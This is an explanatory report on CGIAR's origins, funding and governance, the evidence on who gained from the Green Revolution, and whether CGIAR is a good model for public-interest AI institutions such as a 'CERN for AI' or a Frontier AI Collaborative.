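# CGIAR and the Green Revolution as a model for public-interest AI

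## How CGIAR was built and how it is funded and governed, 1943 to 2026

Some economists and policy writers who want AI research to serve poor countries cite crop breeding as evidence that governments and foundations can pay for such research and give the results away. Their usual example is CGIAR, a network of publicly funded research centres that has bred improved crops for developing countries since 1971.

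CGIAR (2025) reports a research portfolio of just over $900 million a year and more than 9,000 staff in over 85 countries. The letters once stood for Consultative Group on International Agricultural Research, but the organisation now uses them simply as its name (CGIAR, 2025). The network grew out of the Green Revolution, in which high-yielding wheat and rice, grown with fertiliser and irrigation, spread through much of Asia and Latin America from the 1960s. This spread relied on a change in the shape of the wheat and rice plants.

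### Why short plants yielded more

Traditional rice has long, weak stems. Nitrogen fertiliser makes it carry more grain, and the extra weight pulls the stem over, which agronomists call lodging. A lodged plant stops photosynthesising, and its grain rots in the water or is eaten by rats (Hargrove and Coffman, 2006, *Breeding History*). A farmer who used a lot of fertiliser on traditional rice could therefore harvest less than one who used none.

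The International Rice Research Institute (IRRI), which the Ford and Rockefeller foundations set up at Los Baños in the Philippines in 1960, tested whether lodging was the problem. Peter Jennings, its first rice breeder, propped up tall varieties with bamboo sticks. The propped plants yielded about as much as varieties that resist lodging, and they responded well to nitrogen, while the same varieties without sticks did worse the more nitrogen they got. A short plant also puts less of its growth into straw and more into grain, but the bamboo result suggests that staying upright accounted for the larger part of the gain in those early trials.

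The breeders needed a semi-dwarf rice, with a short stem that could carry heavy, well-fertilised grain without falling over. In late 1962 Jennings made 38 crosses. The eighth paired Peta, a tall, vigorous rice from Indonesia, with Dee-geo-woo-gen, a short one from Taiwan. It produced 130 seeds, which all grew into tall plants. Jennings recalled in an interview with Rice Today, IRRI's magazine, that the next generation had three tall plants for every short one, and none of intermediate height.

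That ratio mattered because it suggested that a single recessive gene causes shortness. A plant is short only if it inherits two copies of the gene, as a quarter of a hybrid's offspring do. If many genes had each contributed a little, breeders would have spent years sorting plants of every height. Instead, they could discard the tall plants and know that the short ones would have short offspring.

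Hank Beachell, a breeder from Texas, took over the breeding material in 1963. He picked 298 of the best plants from the third generation, sowed the seed of each in its own row, and kept the third plant of row 288. That line, later named IR8, stood about 120 centimetres tall. It was also insensitive to day length, so farmers at many latitudes could grow it in any season.

In the dry season of 1966, the agronomist S.K. De Datta tested how much IR8 could yield on an experiment station under the best possible management. The average was 9.4 tonnes per hectare and the best trial reached 10.3, at a time when Philippine farms averaged about 1 tonne. Comparing his yields with those of ordinary farms mixes the effect of the seed with the effect of the management. His comparison of IR8 with Peta on the same station is a fairer test, and it showed that IR8's yield rose with added nitrogen while Peta's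 fell.

IRRI released IR8 on 28 November 1966, knowing that the grain was chalky, broke in milling and went hard after cooking. The seed committee decided that growing enough rice was more important than its quality. In the second half of that year, 2,359 Filipino farmers came to the institute for seed.

Popular accounts disagree about who bred IR8. Robert Chandler, IRRI's first director, credited Jennings with choosing the parents and making the cross, Beachell with finding the winning line, and the geneticist Te-Tzu Chang with alerting the breeders to Taiwan's short varieties. The chronology in Rice Today's *Changing the world with seeds* is consistent with Chandler's account of Jennings and Beachell, and credits De Datta with demonstrating the yield. Others had bred semi-dwarf rice before IRRI. Breeders in mainland China had released varieties that went largely unnoticed abroad, and an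 offspring of Dee-geo-woo-gen was widely used in Taiwan, although pests and disease hit it hard.

### From a Mexican wheat programme to a club of donors

Norman Borlaug, the best-known figure of the Green Revolution, worked on wheat for the Rockefeller Foundation, which had opened an Office of Special Studies in Mexico in 1943 to raise the country's crop yields. In 1946 a geneticist with the American occupation forces in Japan sent seed of Norin 10, a short wheat with a dwarfing gene, to Orville Vogel at Washington State University. Vogel later sent seed carrying the gene to Borlaug in Mexico. Borlaug's most successful semi-dwarf wheat then spread to Pakistan, Turkey, Iran and India.

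The Mexican office became the International Maize and Wheat Improvement Center (CIMMYT), according to SAIFood's Canadian overview, *CGIAR From Philanthropy to Global Collaboration*. By the end of the 1960s, two centres for tropical agriculture had also opened, CIAT in Colombia and IITA in Nigeria, and costs were outgrowing what the foundations could pay. Rockefeller hosted a meeting of possible donors at Bellagio, Italy, in 1969. The World Bank, the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization and the UN Development Programme agreed to be sponsors, and CGIAR was founded with four centres on 19 May 1971. Cold War politics helped, because American officials hoped that larger harvests would keep villages in Asia and Latin America from coming under communist control.

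The original CGIAR was a loose arrangement. Donors met to share information and decide what to fund, while each centre kept its own board and legal standing. A Technical Advisory Committee of outside experts, led by the Australian economist Sir John Crawford, advised the donors on which problems to fund. When a crop or region was neglected, the committee usually recommended creating a new centre.

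Two working habits from the rice and wheat years carried over. One was the free exchange of germplasm, the seeds and other living plant material that breeders use to develop new varieties. When Jennings arrived in 1961, IRRI had about 300 rice varieties. He and Chang wrote to rice workers in some 60 countries asking for small samples, and within two or three years they had several thousand. In return, IRRI offered what Beachell called "free access to all of our genetic material". Jennings remarked much later that moving seed between countries was easy in those days, implying that it no longer is. The centres' genebanks, the cold stores that keep such collections alive, now hold about 700,000 samples, according to CGIAR's *Chair's Summary* (2026).

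The other habit was to leave final testing, release and seed multiplication to national programmes, the countries' own public agricultural research services. IRRI sent out promising lines, and from 1965 partners in the Philippines, Hong Kong, Malaysia, Thailand and Taiwan tried them in their own fields. Countries then released what suited them, often under their own names. IR8 became Magyaw in Burma, Padi Ria in Malaysia and Milagro Filipino in Mexico. In India in 1967, a farmer in Andhra Pradesh, Nekkanti Subba Rao, followed government instructions to supervise a demonstration and seed multiplication on about 2,000 hectares. IRRI, based in the Philippines, had no authority to organise such work. The centres' free material was worth much less in countries without a service able to test and multiply seed.

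### Why companies left this work to donors

Rice and wheat mostly pollinate themselves, so grain saved from one harvest will grow into the same variety the next year. A company that breeds a better wheat can sell it to a farmer only once, because the farmer can then replant saved grain and share it with neighbours. By contrast, the offspring of hybrid maize lose much of their vigour, so farmers buy fresh seed every season, and private firms have invested heavily in the crop. Companies have even less to gain from breeding rice and wheat for smallholders, who often farm less than two hectares and have little to spend on seed even in the first year.

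Economists would say that an improved self-pollinating variety is close to a public good, because one farmer's use of it leaves no less for others and it is hard to exclude people who have not paid. The seed itself is an ordinary product, since two farmers cannot sow the same grain. An international public good has the properties of a public good across borders, as when wheat bred in Mexico fed people in Pakistan. Governments that act separately and weigh only the gains to their own farmers will therefore spend too little on breeding.

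This is the case for a pooled fund, but it also explains the fund's weakness. Each donor gets the benefit, or the credit, whether or not it pays the common costs, so it is tempted to let others pay to run the genebank freezers and to spend its own money on a project it can claim as its own.

### More centres, more goals and tied money

CGIAR had 13 centres by 1983 and 18 a decade later. It expanded into livestock, fish, forests, water and food policy, and mergers later reduced the number of centres. Sources now give 13 or 15, depending on how they count two pairs of combined centres. The Alliance of Bioversity International and CIAT's *Legal Information* explains that the two bodies have run as one organisation since 2019, with one director general and one board, but remain separate legal entities because each has its own agreement with its host country. The CGIAR (2023) integration agreement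 therefore lists them separately. The forestry centres CIFOR and ICRAF have also combined and now use the name Landscape Alliance. CGIAR's website listed 13 centres in November 2026, counting each pair as one; counting all four bodies gives 15. CGIAR's announcement of its new board chair gives 12, probably because the Landscape Alliance had not yet taken up its seat on the board, which the donors' council was still urging it to do in June 2026.

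The way donors pay has changed more than the number of centres. Donors can put money into a common trust fund for the network to allocate (Window 1) or direct it to a particular programme (Window 2). Under Window 3, as CGIAR describes it, they pay for projects they define themselves. They can also make a separate agreement with one centre. Window 3 and these separate agreements supply most of the restricted funding, which is tied to a particular project and which the centre cannot move to its own priorities. Restricted funding suits a field trial with a start and an end, but it is a poor fit for a breeding programme and a slightly worse one for a genebank.

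CGIAR has tried to encourage donors to give to its pooled funds. Donors' seats on its governing council depend on their past contributions, and the *Inception Report* counts a dollar given to Window 1 three times as much as a dollar given to a project. Projected pooled contributions have still fallen. CGIAR (2024) budgeted for $308 million in new pooled contributions for 2024. CGIAR expected $301 million for 2025 and set a baseline of $201.7 million for 2026, about a third below the 2024 level.

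The fall coincides with a general retreat from foreign aid. The United States closed its aid agency, USAID, in 2025, and several European governments cut their aid budgets. In her presentation *EMD Update*, CGIAR's executive managing director, Elouafi (2026), reported a budget shortfall for 2025 and ranked long-term funding as the network's most significant structural risk. She also reported that funding increased in 2026, which is hard to reconcile with the budgets unless CGIAR received much less than the expected $301 million in 2025 or more than planned in 2026. Individual centres are also under financial strain. The Alliance of Bioversity International and CIAT's *Finances* shows revenue of $177 million in 2025 against $188 million of work carried out, and reserves for about 86 days.

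### Reorganising, again

CGIAR was a loose club in 1971 and has since had a series of central structures. After a reform abolished its two governing bodies, a System Council of donors and other members first met in 2016 (IISD, 2016). One CGIAR, an attempt to make the centres act as a single organisation, followed in 2020. The design in CGIAR (2020) would have given a common group of eight to ten people two-thirds of the votes on every centre's board. The centres signed an integration agreement in February 2023. That May, in CGIAR's *Chair's Summary* (2023), the council's chair celebrated "a unified governance structure", the first in the network's history.

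It lasted three years. CGIAR's *Chair's Summary* (2025) records that in December 2025 the council ordered another change, to be made by 1 July 2026. According to CGIAR's announcement, the central board has consisted of 12 centre board chairs and six independent members since 15 June 2026. The centres' chairs therefore hold two-thirds of the seats, which reverses the One CGIAR plan, under which central appointees were to be put in charge of the centres' boards. In *Report from the Integrated Partnership Board Chair to the System Council*, Merckx (2026), the outgoing chair, warned of "reform fatigue".

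### The June 2026 critique and CGIAR's position

Two days after the new board took office, the Crawford Fund, an Australian charity named after Sir John Crawford, presented *Driving Strategic Investments in International Agricultural Research* (2026), a paper it had written with the Food Security Leadership Council in the United States. Cary Fowler and Shaun Coffey, who head the two groups, describe themselves as having defended the centres for half a century. The paper is full of praise for the breeding work and the 11 genebanks, but it is much more critical of how CGIAR spends its money and runs itself.

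The paper estimates the network's combined 2024 budget at about $1 billion, less than 1 percent of world spending on agricultural research, and finds that donors gave only about a third of it to the network as a whole or to its established initiatives. That share looks roughly right, since the $308 million of new pooled money budgeted for the year is close to a third of $1 billion, though CGIAR estimates that its shared initiatives, platforms and science group projects make up about 40 percent of the portfolio by value. Fowler and Coffey want donors to give at least 75 percent as general support.

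They also object to mission creep. CGIAR's current plan has eight science programmes, a programme for scaling up results, three "accelerators" and five impact areas that range from nutrition to gender equality to climate. The two groups want the centres to return to farm productivity, within environmental limits, and treat the other goals as effects of doing that well. They call the governance structures top-heavy and propose shrinking the headquarters in southern France to a small team working from the centres. Their complaint about cost is the weakest part of the paper because it gives no figure for what the headquarters spends. Their argument about reform is better. Centres compete for the same project grants, and the two groups think reorganisation will not make them cooperate while the grants stay as they are.

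CGIAR does not appear to have answered the paper directly. In the paper's covering statement, the Crawford Fund's *Strengthening international agricultural research for a more food secure world* (2026), Coffey quotes Elouafi's wish for a system "smaller in bureaucracy, larger in ambition, and clearer in purpose", but Elouafi had presented those words to the council a week earlier, so they were not a reply. In its summary of that meeting, published the day after the Crawford Fund's statement, the council agrees that unrestricted money is central and promises that the next strategy will not be another reform. However, it keeps all five impact areas and schedules a discussion of each, so the disagreement about goals remains. The critics' best argument is that nobody else will breed crops for poor farmers on this scale, whereas many organisations work on nutrition or gender. But a government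 that has to defend its aid budget to voters may find it easier to fund work on climate or nutrition than on yield, so a narrower CGIAR could end up with less money.

CGIAR is looking for income that does not depend on donors' yearly decisions. Its *Final Report Working Group on Innovative Finance Modalities* (2025) proposes an endowment, a paid technical role in a carbon-credit deal between Ethiopia and the United Arab Emirates, and a commercial arm, CGIAR Impact Ventures, to license and sell the centres' innovations. The working group's target was $100 million. The carbon deal covers 13 million credits at perhaps $1 to $3 each for CGIAR, a total of $13 million to $39 million, and an endowment earning 3 percent would need more than $3 billion in capital to reach the target by itself. The commercial arm's income is not limited in this way, but it would come from charging for some of what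 the centres produce, and the working group cautions that commercial incentives could restrict who benefits. In May 2026 the board under Merckx approved rules that let management begin pilots.

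## What the Green Revolution achieved and who gained

Between 1960 and 2000, wheat yields in developing countries roughly tripled and rice yields doubled. Hardly anyone disputes that harvests grew, but researchers have argued about who got the extra income and how much of the growth came from the seeds that the international centres gave away.

### The early warnings and the return to North Arcot

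The first prominent assessments were pessimistic. Francine Frankel, an American political scientist, warned in *India's Green Revolution* (1971) that large farmers were taking most of the gains, and the economist Keith Griffin made a similar case in *The Political Economy of Agrarian Change* (1974). Such critics expected small landowners to miss out on the new seed and eventually lose their land to richer neighbours. They also expected landlords to evict tenants to farm the land themselves, and machines to replace labourers. The national harvest could then grow while the poor ate less, because families that had lost their land or wages could not buy the extra rice.

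Farmers with more land tended to adopt the new seed first because they could pay for fertiliser months before the harvest and could survive a failed crop. But when researchers surveyed villages in the early 1970s, the seed had arrived only a few years earlier, so it was too soon to tell whether smaller farmers would adopt it later or remain excluded. Researchers had to return to the villages to find out.

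Researchers from the universities of Cambridge and Madras surveyed households in North Arcot, a rice-growing district of Tamil Nadu in southern India, in 1973/74. A team led by Peter Hazell and C. Ramasamy repeated the survey in 1982/83 and 1983/84. The district was poor. *North Arcot and the Green Revolution*, by Ramasamy, Hazell and Aiyasamy, gives its output per head as about $95 in 1980/81, against an Indian average of $260 in 1983.

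*The Green Revolution Reconsidered* (Hazell and Ramasamy, 1991) reports a resurvey that contradicted the pessimists. Small farmers took up the new rice later than large ones, but virtually all farmers eventually grew it. Small farmers and landless labourers gained proportionally as much as large farmers did.

Several things probably helped small farmers catch up. Rice seed, unlike a tractor, works as well on half a hectare as on ten. A farmer who waits can watch a neighbour's field before risking his own, and can then get seed from the neighbour, since the grain breeds true. Labourers gained because heavier crops take more work to harvest and thresh. They gained even though more people were looking for work. *The Green Revolution Reconsidered* reports census figures showing that the population of the 11 survey villages grew by about 15 percent between 1971 and 1981.

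The result has limits. Equal proportional gains still widen the gap in rupees. If every income rises by half, a household on 1,000 rupees gains 500 and one on 10,000 gains 5,000, so a critic who measures inequality in rupees can find it growing in the same villages. Group averages also hide families that lost ground, and *The Green Revolution in North Arcot* (Harriss, 1991) examines how the positions of individual households changed. Hazell's employer, the International Food Policy Research Institute, is itself a CGIAR centre. North Arcot's farmers could irrigate rice, so their experience is a poor guide to places where farmers depend on rain.

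### Cheaper food

Many poor people gained from the new seeds without planting them, because food became cheaper. Landless labourers and townspeople buy their food, and so do many smallholders whose plots do not feed the family all year. Evenson and Gollin (2003), in *Assessing the impact of the green revolution, 1960 to 2000*, concluded that consumers generally benefited from falling food prices, while farmers benefited only where their costs fell by more than prices did.

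An invented example shows how this divides farmers. Suppose rice sells for $100 a tonne and costs $80 to grow. New seed cuts the cost to $60, and the larger harvest pushes the price down to $85. Farmers with the new seed now earn $25 a tonne instead of $20 and have more tonnes to sell, while those who still grow the old variety earn only $5 a tonne.

The people most likely to lose from lower grain prices were therefore farmers who sold grain but could not use the new varieties, usually because they had no irrigation. A neighbour on equally dry land who bought more grain than he sold would have gained. This is one reason the number of adopters is a poor measure of the effect on poverty.

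### Estimates for whole economies

Village studies cannot measure what happens when cheaper food frees people to leave farming for work in a distant city. Earlier estimates of what would have happened without the international centres, including work from Evenson and Gollin's research programme, relied on simulations of food markets, so their results depended on assumptions about farmers and prices. Gollin, Hansen and Wingender (2021), in *Two Blades of Grass*, used the historical record instead.

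For each of 16 crops, they started from the year when an international centre first released a high-yielding variety. These releases began with wheat in 1965 and rice in 1966, but sorghum followed only in 1983, cassava in 1984 and yams in 1990. Within each of 90 developing countries, they compared the yields of crops that had new varieties with those of crops that did not. Yields in the two groups followed the same trend before a release. Ten years after a release, the improved crop's yield was on average 9 percent higher relative to the others, and after 40 years it was 75 percent higher.

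They then combined these gains with what each country grew in the early 1960s. A country that already grew a lot of rice received a large early boost, regardless of how well its government ran the economy. By 2010 the new varieties had raised food-crop yields in the average country by 44 percent, not counting any shift of land or labour towards the improved crops.

Gollin and colleagues estimate that a ten-year delay to the Green Revolution would have cut income per head in the developing world by 17 percent, or $1,273, in 2010. The loss would have been $392 per head in today's least developed countries. The effect is larger than the gain on farms because workers moved into more productive jobs. Families also had fewer children, so the delay would have added 223 million people to the developing world's population.

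They also calculated that income per head would have been about half its actual level without the Green Revolution. They distrust that figure because it assumes that no company or national institute would ever have bred similar crops. Their estimate for a ten-year delay is the better guide to what the centres contributed.

The yield estimates are more reliable than the income estimates. Many of the big rice growers of the 1960s were in East and Southeast Asia, where several economies later grew quickly through manufacturing for export, so some of the income gain attributed to the Green Revolution may have come from manufacturing. Gollin and colleagues find no significant difference in growth before 1965 between countries that relied heavily on wheat, rice and maize and other countries, and they find the later income gain for each of the three crops separately. These findings make coincidence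 less likely but do not rule it out. Their totals also omit environmental damage. Gollin sat on CGIAR's impact assessment panel while writing early drafts of the paper.

### Why $47 billion a year is not a 47-fold return

The most quoted recent figures come from the economists Keith Fuglie and Ruben Echeverria (2024), who combined surveys of farmers and experts with seed sales and DNA tests of plants in farmers' fields. According to CGIAR's *New report* (2024), they found CGIAR-related crop technologies on at least 221 million hectares in 92 countries by 2020, with benefits worth $47 billion a year and $1,334 billion in total since 1961. The total averages about $22 billion a year over six decades, so $47 billion is presumably the annual benefit by the end of that period.

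The Crawford Fund paper of June 2026 gives the return on crop breeding as 10 to 1. It also prints the $47 billion close to CGIAR's budget of about $1 billion, but dividing one by the other would suggest a much higher return.

The division ignores timing. Farmers in 2020 were growing varieties that breeders had worked on for decades, and today's budget will produce most of its benefits in the 2030s and later. Economists discount later benefits, usually by 5 percent a year, so a dollar that arrives in 20 years is worth 38 cents today, and one that arrives in 30 years is worth 23 cents. Discounting on its own would bring the return below 47, but today's budget overstates what the older varieties cost, because CGIAR was much smaller when it did the early work. In 2016 prices, it spent an average of $153 million a year in 1972–76 and $409 million a year in 1982–86.

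The larger problem is deciding how much credit CGIAR deserves, because national programmes did much of the work and spent far more money. Alston, Pardey and Rao (2020) estimate in *The Payoff to Investing in CGIAR Research* that public agricultural research in developing countries cost about $2,569 billion between 1960 and 2010, 43 times what CGIAR spent. Both sums are in 2016 dollars, with interest added at 5 percent a year.

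Alston and colleagues show how much it matters who gets credit for the benefits of crop research. They took nine large evaluations, with combined benefits of $1,783 billion, and calculated the ratio of benefits to costs in several ways.

| Share of benefits credited to CGIAR | Costs counted | Benefit per dollar |
|---|---|---|
| All | The six centres involved ($44.5 billion) | $40 |
| Half | The six centres involved | $20 |
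| A quarter | The six centres involved | $10 |
| A quarter | All of CGIAR ($59.7 billion) | $7.50 |

The first row is close to the tempting figure of 47. The third assumes that half the benefits came from something other than public research, such as extra fertiliser, and by convention splits the rest equally between CGIAR and the national programmes. Alston and colleagues call it "adventurous" to give CGIAR half the credit for all the gains, given how much more the national programmes spent.

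They calculated their headline return of 10 to 1 separately, by converting published estimates of the return on CGIAR's research to a common 5 percent discount rate and taking the median, which was about 10. A cruder check used the total value of farm productivity growth in developing countries. Assuming research caused half of that growth, the combined return on CGIAR and national research was roughly between 7 to 1 and 10 to 1.

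The 10 to 1 return may apply only to successful crop breeding, not to everything CGIAR does, because evaluators prefer to study successes and virtually all the estimates concern crops. One study of Asian rice supplies about two-thirds of the benefits in the table. The foundation that paid for the work calls itself an advocacy organisation in the foreword to *The Magic of CGIAR Research* (2020), the short version of the study. Still, even a return of 3 to 1 would justify the spending, and the evidence would have to be very wrong for the true return to be lower than that.

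### Seeds, or subsidy and water?

Some writers think the seeds get too much credit. Issues in Science and Technology's *How to Improve the Social Benefits of Agricultural Research* argues this about India, where food production had been rising steadily for more than 15 years before farmers took up the new wheat in 1967. That wheat yielded well only with fertiliser and irrigation, and it needed an expanded advisory service to reach farmers quickly. A stronger version of the argument is that public spending on water and fertiliser was the main cause of the gains and the seeds contributed little.

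The new varieties may not explain all of the early rise in output, because output also grows when farmers plough more land. Gollin and colleagues provide a better test by comparing crops within the same country and year, which removes the effect of anything that helped all crops equally, such as good rains, a general fertiliser subsidy or the spread of tractors. The improved crops still pulled ahead, and only after the new varieties came out. Wheat yields also began to climb around the time the new wheats arrived, in the 1950s in Mexico but only in the late 1960s in India.

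This does not fully answer the sceptics. Governments often supported wheat and rice specifically, with guaranteed prices and irrigation, and the method cannot separate the effects of that support from those of the seed if both came at once. The estimates are also averages over many countries, so they do not give India's share.

But the strong version is hard to reconcile with the field evidence. Gollin and colleagues cite research in which high-yielding varieties typically produce at least 50 percent more than traditional ones with the same inputs. Tall rice falls over when heavily fertilised, so subsidising fertiliser for the old varieties would have produced much less grain in India. The new rice would also have fallen short without fertiliser or water. Seed and everything else each raised the value of the other, so it makes little sense to divide the gain between them.

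### Dry land, falling water tables and lost crops

Because the seeds needed water, irrigated and rainy districts gained most, and dry regions of India and other Asian countries fell behind. People in the dry regions benefited somewhat from cheaper grain and from seasonal work in the richer districts. Breeders later tried to adapt wheat, rice and maize to dry land, but this raised yields less than they had hoped. Improving millet, which already suits such land, might have helped more.

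The policies that spread the seeds also did damage. In Punjab, the centre of India's wheat boom, farmers added irrigated rice to their wheat, and the state supplied electricity for their pumps free or almost free. They had little reason to limit pumping, and the water table has fallen for decades. Subsidies for farm chemicals also encouraged overuse, and pesticides have harmed people's health and polluted water. Most of the damage came from these subsidies, and a government could in principle have promoted the seeds without them. But farmers came to depend on the subsidies, and politicians have found them very hard to withdraw.

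Diets also became less varied. Price supports for wheat and rice led Indian farmers to plant fewer pulses and millets, which supply protein, iron and zinc. Pulses became more expensive, and households at every income level ate less of them. In the Philippines, intensive rice growing destroyed the wild greens and fish that poor families used to collect from the paddies. The Green Revolution therefore reduced calorie shortages much more than vitamin and mineral shortages.

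The record on land is better. Gollin and colleagues find that higher yields kept the area under food crops smaller than it would otherwise have been, which spared some forest and grassland. Mantell (2003) quotes Evenson and Gollin's reply to environmental critics that it is "unclear what alternative scenario" would have fed the growing population with less harm. This is a fair defence of the seeds, but it does little to justify free pumping.

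### Why Africa gained less, and the dispute over AGRA

Alston and colleagues report that farm output per unit of input rose by 164 percent in Asia and the Pacific between 1961 and 2016, but by only 29 percent in sub-Saharan Africa. Sub-Saharan Africa received 42 percent of CGIAR's spending in 1972–76, though part of that went on building new centres, and 50 percent in 2012–16, so neglect by CGIAR does not explain the region's slower growth.

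The release dates explain some of the gap. African farmers rely heavily on cassava, sorghum, millet and yams, and the centres had no high-yielding varieties of these crops until the 1980s or later. Wheat and rice breeders could begin with good lines from North America, Europe and Japan, but nobody had done comparable work on cassava. When improved varieties came, they raised yields by less. Little of Africa's farmland is irrigated, and fields vary widely. In some 2,000 soybean trials across ten African countries, yields differed more from field to field than between countries or years, so a farmer can learn less from a neighbour's success than in an irrigated rice district.

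Weak national programmes made matters worse. A third of African governments' research services spent less in 2015 than in 2000, after adjusting for inflation. Even so, adoption of improved varieties has picked up. Gollin and colleagues cite scattered evidence that the share of land planted with them rose as much in the 2000s as in the previous four decades. Nigeria is now one of the three countries that benefit most from CGIAR's crops, along with India and China.

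The Rockefeller and Gates foundations tried to speed this up in 2006 by founding the Alliance for a Green Revolution in Africa (AGRA). *Bill Gates Should Stop Telling Africans What Kind of Agriculture Africans Need*, an opinion article by AGRA's opponents in Scientific American, cites an analysis by African and German civil society groups. After 14 years and more than $1 billion, the analysis found no evidence of higher incomes for small producers and no significant rise in productivity. The number of undernourished people in AGRA's countries had risen by 31 percent.

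The last figure is the weakest. It counts undernourished people, and sub-Saharan Africa's population grew by more than a third over that time, so the proportion who were undernourished probably did not rise. National statistics also mostly describe farmers whom AGRA never reached. The finding on incomes is harder to dismiss, because AGRA existed to raise them. Mathematica, a research firm that evaluated AGRA's strategy for 2017–2021, also concluded that the alliance had missed its main goal for smallholders' incomes and food security. These two results suggest that selling seed and fertiliser to farmers who depend on rain and have uncertain buyers raises incomes much less reliably than the same package did in irrigated Asia. They do not show that improved seed cannot work in Africa.

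### When poor farmers gained

Smallholders did well where the new seed was for a crop they already grew and they could get its complements, the other things a technology needs to be worth using. For wheat and rice these were mainly water, fertiliser, and credit to buy inputs before the harvest. Asian governments supplied much of this by subsidising inputs and loans. They also guaranteed prices and restricted trade in food, and the strongest national programmes, in India and China, adapted the centres' varieties to local conditions. Guaranteed prices mattered most to late adopters, who would otherwise have borne the cost of learning a new method while their neighbours' harvests pushed prices down.

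Land rights and markets mattered too. Vietnam was chronically short of food while its farmers worked in collectives. The government then let families run their own farms, invested in markets and opened trade in farm products, and the country became a major exporter of rice. High-yielding rice had been available to any country since 1966, but Vietnamese farmers had little reason to use it fully until they could keep and sell what they grew.

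Jobs and food prices mattered more to landless people than access to seed. They gained where bigger harvests required more workers and where the extra grain made food cheaper, as long as employers did not use the new profits to replace them with machines.

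## Proposals to apply the model to AI, and whether the comparison holds

In April 2020, the economist Daron Acemoglu called for "a Green Revolution for AI" in the commentary outlet Project Syndicate. He worries that AI will replace workers in poor countries who have little but their labour to sell. The new rice, by contrast, benefited landless labourers partly because larger harvests required more workers.

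### Acemoglu's argument

Acemoglu argues that companies in rich countries want software that can do a worker's job because they pay high wages, and the few American and Chinese firms that do most AI research build it for them. In India and Brazil, workers are plentiful and cheap but capital is expensive, so software that replaces labour with capital suits those countries poorly. Economists of the 1970s and 1980s called this "inappropriate technology". Acemoglu thinks seeds are a similar case, because research for temperate farms produces little that suits the tropics.

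As a hypothetical example, a system that costs $10,000 a year and replaces one clerk would save $30,000 where clerks earn $40,000, but lose $7,000 where they earn $3,000. Employers in the poorer country would not buy it, and foreign customers would keep hiring clerks there. If the price fell below $3,000, those customers could do without the clerks. *Artificial Intelligence, Globalization, and Strategies for Economic Development* (Korinek and Stiglitz, 2021) applies this worry to whole countries, because AI that saves labour and raw materials lowers the value of what many poor countries export. A government can tax the winners within its borders to compensate the losers, but no government can do this between countries.

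Acemoglu argues that governments and researchers in the United States and Western Europe should steer AI towards tools that help workers, such as aids for teachers and health workers or advice for farmers and small manufacturers. He doubts that this will go far while companies pay for the research and choose its direction, so he also calls on developing countries to set out their own plans for AI and start building, with money and coordination from bodies such as the United Nations. He does not say what kind of institution would do the work, what it would cost or who would own the results.

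The diagnosis looks weaker now than it did in 2020. The World Bank's *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) mainly argues that software that does part of an expert's job may suit poor countries well, because they have plenty of workers but few doctors, agronomists and experienced teachers. It also reports that more than half the users of ChatGPT, Claude, DeepSeek and Gemini in 2025 were in developing countries. Commercial AI has therefore spread to places where temperate wheat would not have grown, though unevenly. In April 2025 nearly 25 percent of internet users in high-income countries had taken up ChatGPT, against 0.7 percent in low-income ones. Acemoglu's fear applies better to countries that sell call-centre and back-office work, where automation is already putting pressure on jobs, than to poor countries as a whole.

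Acemoglu's history also needs correcting. He writes that "most of the intellectual leadership came from developing countries" and credits IR8 to two Indian agronomists, Surajit De Datta and Gurdev Khush, working with Western researchers such as Beachell. But Jennings and Beachell bred it, and De Datta tested how much it could yield. Khush bred many of IRRI's later varieties but joined the institute after IR8's release. The Rockefeller and Ford foundations also did more than provide money. SAIFood credits them with changing how agricultural science was organised.

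People in developing countries supplied much of the Green Revolution's plant material and did most of the adaptation. The parent plants of the rice variety IR8 came from Asia, and national programmes in developing countries spent far more than the international centres. However, American foundations set up the central institutes and chose their early goals. The history is therefore a better precedent for a foreign-funded institute with strong local partners than for the "homegrown" effort that Acemoglu has in mind.

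### What other proposals copy instead

Loose comparisons between AI and the Green Revolution are common. For example, *AI to Fight World Hunger* (Swanson, Curtis and colleagues, 2026) places AI after the Green Revolution in a timeline of farming revolutions. Proposals to copy the Green Revolution's institutions are much rarer. Acemoglu's article appears to be the only prominent one, and it covers the institutions in a single paragraph. Writers who have worked out designs for international AI bodies have mostly drawn on other models.

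Their favourite model is CERN, the European physics laboratory. *Chatham House* calls an international research coalition of this kind an "increasingly prominent proposal".

The coalition that Chatham House describes would pool research across borders because of the cost. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) explains that physicists needed machines that no university and few countries could afford, so governments bought them together. A "CERN for AI" could offer computing power to large research projects, or it could train a model and pass it to licensed organisations in each member country to run or adapt to local uses.

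CERN brings researchers to one very expensive site, whereas CGIAR has centres in many countries, each working on particular crops or problems, and sends unfinished material to national programmes. A CGIAR-style network for AI might have one centre for African languages and another for tropical diseases. It would share data and models as the crop centres share germplasm, and leave final testing and release to each country. This design suits work that many small teams can do in parallel but would be a poor way to train one enormous model.

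*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) uses CERN as the model for a safety research project, but health funds as the model for a body that would spread access to AI. Gavi negotiates bulk contracts for vaccines and promises companies a market before a vaccine exists. The Global Fund pays for work against AIDS, tuberculosis and malaria. A "Frontier AI Collaborative" based on these funds would pool money from governments and aid programmes, then buy or develop AI for people whom the market serves badly. It would focus mainly on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems of their time.

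A body that mainly buys access could start sooner than a research network, because the companies have already built the product. But the companies would still own it, and the buyer would have to pay again each year. CGIAR's centres, by contrast, breed their own varieties, and a country that has the seed can multiply it without permission. Ho and colleagues, several of whom worked at Google DeepMind or OpenAI, doubt that access alone would do much for people without infrastructure or training. They are also unsure that their proposed Collaborative would be a better use of money than other aid.

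*An Alternative to Regulation* (2023) defines public AI as AI models for general use that governments or other public bodies fund, provide and govern. Its advocates propose going further than CGIAR in one respect, because a public body would also keep the service running, whereas CGIAR's crop centres left farming to farmers. In *Public AI is the new multilateralism*, Taylor and Tan want middle-sized powers to expand a non-profit service that gives people web access to open models such as Switzerland's Apertus. They also propose an "Airbus for AI", after the aircraft maker that European governments backed in the 1970s to compete with Boeing. Airbus is a precedent for catching up with a rich competitor, which CGIAR never had to do.

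Another approach is to certify AI systems as digital public goods, meaning open technologies that meet a UN-backed standard for licensing, privacy and social benefit. In *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods*, Stinckwich, Wong and colleagues (2026) interviewed experts and surveyed 37 people to find out why this has hardly happened. They report that very few AI systems meet the standard, and according to a foreword, none has formal recognition. One difficulty is that publishing an AI system's code reveals little about how it will behave, and its makers may have no right to publish the data behind it. The sample is small, but the main conclusion, that a free licence does little for people who lack the computers and skills to use the system, is persuasive.

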